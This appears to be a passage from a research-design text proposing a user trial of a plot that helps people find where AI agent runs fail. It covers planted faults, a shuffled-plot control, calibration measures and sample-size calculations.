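A trial needs faults whose location is known, because annotators can't always tell where an ordinary failure began. For *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), annotators had to discuss ambiguous failures until they agreed, for example when either bad reasoning or an uninformative tool result could be to blame. Researchers can plant a fault by changing one step of a successful run (a wrong file, a wrong unit, an ignored error message) and letting the agent continue. They keep the run if it fails and if undoing the change makes most reruns succeed.

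Participants should work with sets of runs, because the plot is mainly for choosing among many runs. Each person could get six sets of 60 runs, with 15 minutes for each set. In four sets, a dozen failed runs share one planted fault, and the task is to name the fault and the step where it enters. In the other two, the failures have unrelated causes, and the right answer is that there is no common fault. These two sets are included because a plot may lead people to explain a meaningless cluster. They also prevent a problem that Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues may have had. In their collection, 450 of the 500 solutions were wrong, so a person who called every solution wrong could have scored well on detection.

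The runs should also be realistically long. In a study of *Atlas* (2026), a tool for reviewing research agents, the runs averaged 84 minutes and produced about 170 files and other items each.

The researchers randomly assign people to four groups. Every group gets the same text and search function, and sees the outcome of every run.

| Group | What the comparison with the real plot shows |
|---|---|
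| Text alone | Whether adding the plot helps at all |
| Text with a timeline | Whether the plot is a better use of the screen |
| Text with the real plot | – |
| Text with a shuffled plot | Whether the positions of the dots matter |

The shuffled plot used as a control has to look genuine. In the expert rankings of projections, the t-SNE and UMAP plots with deliberately bad settings came last every time, so people can recognise a bad plot. Moving every dot to a random position would tangle the smooth paths and show people which plot is the control. It is better to give each run the whole path of another run with a similar number of steps, because this keeps the clusters and smooth curves but makes each dot's position unrelated to its text.

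The main measures are how long people take to answer, whether they name the right step, and whether their confidence is misplaced. People state how sure they are of each answer, and their average confidence is compared with how often they are right. Someone who is 90 per cent sure on average but right 60 per cent of the time has a gap of 30 points.

Such a trial would have to be much larger than most of the existing studies. Suppose people find the right answer in 60 per cent of the sets with text alone and in 75 per cent with the plot. Each group would need about 150 independent answers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold. But if each person gives six answers, those answers are not independent. If the correlation between them is 0.2, each group needs twice as many answers, or 300 from 50 people. Using a stricter threshold to allow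 for three comparisons raises this to about 66 people per group.

If people do equally well with the real and shuffled plots, and better than with text alone, the benefit comes from having something to click on, and a simple list of steps might work as well. If the timeline group does as well as the real-plot group, the timeline is the safer choice because it cannot create false clusters. The most worrying result would be if the shuffled-plot group were as confident as the real-plot group but right less often, because people would be trusting the plot whether or not it contained any information.
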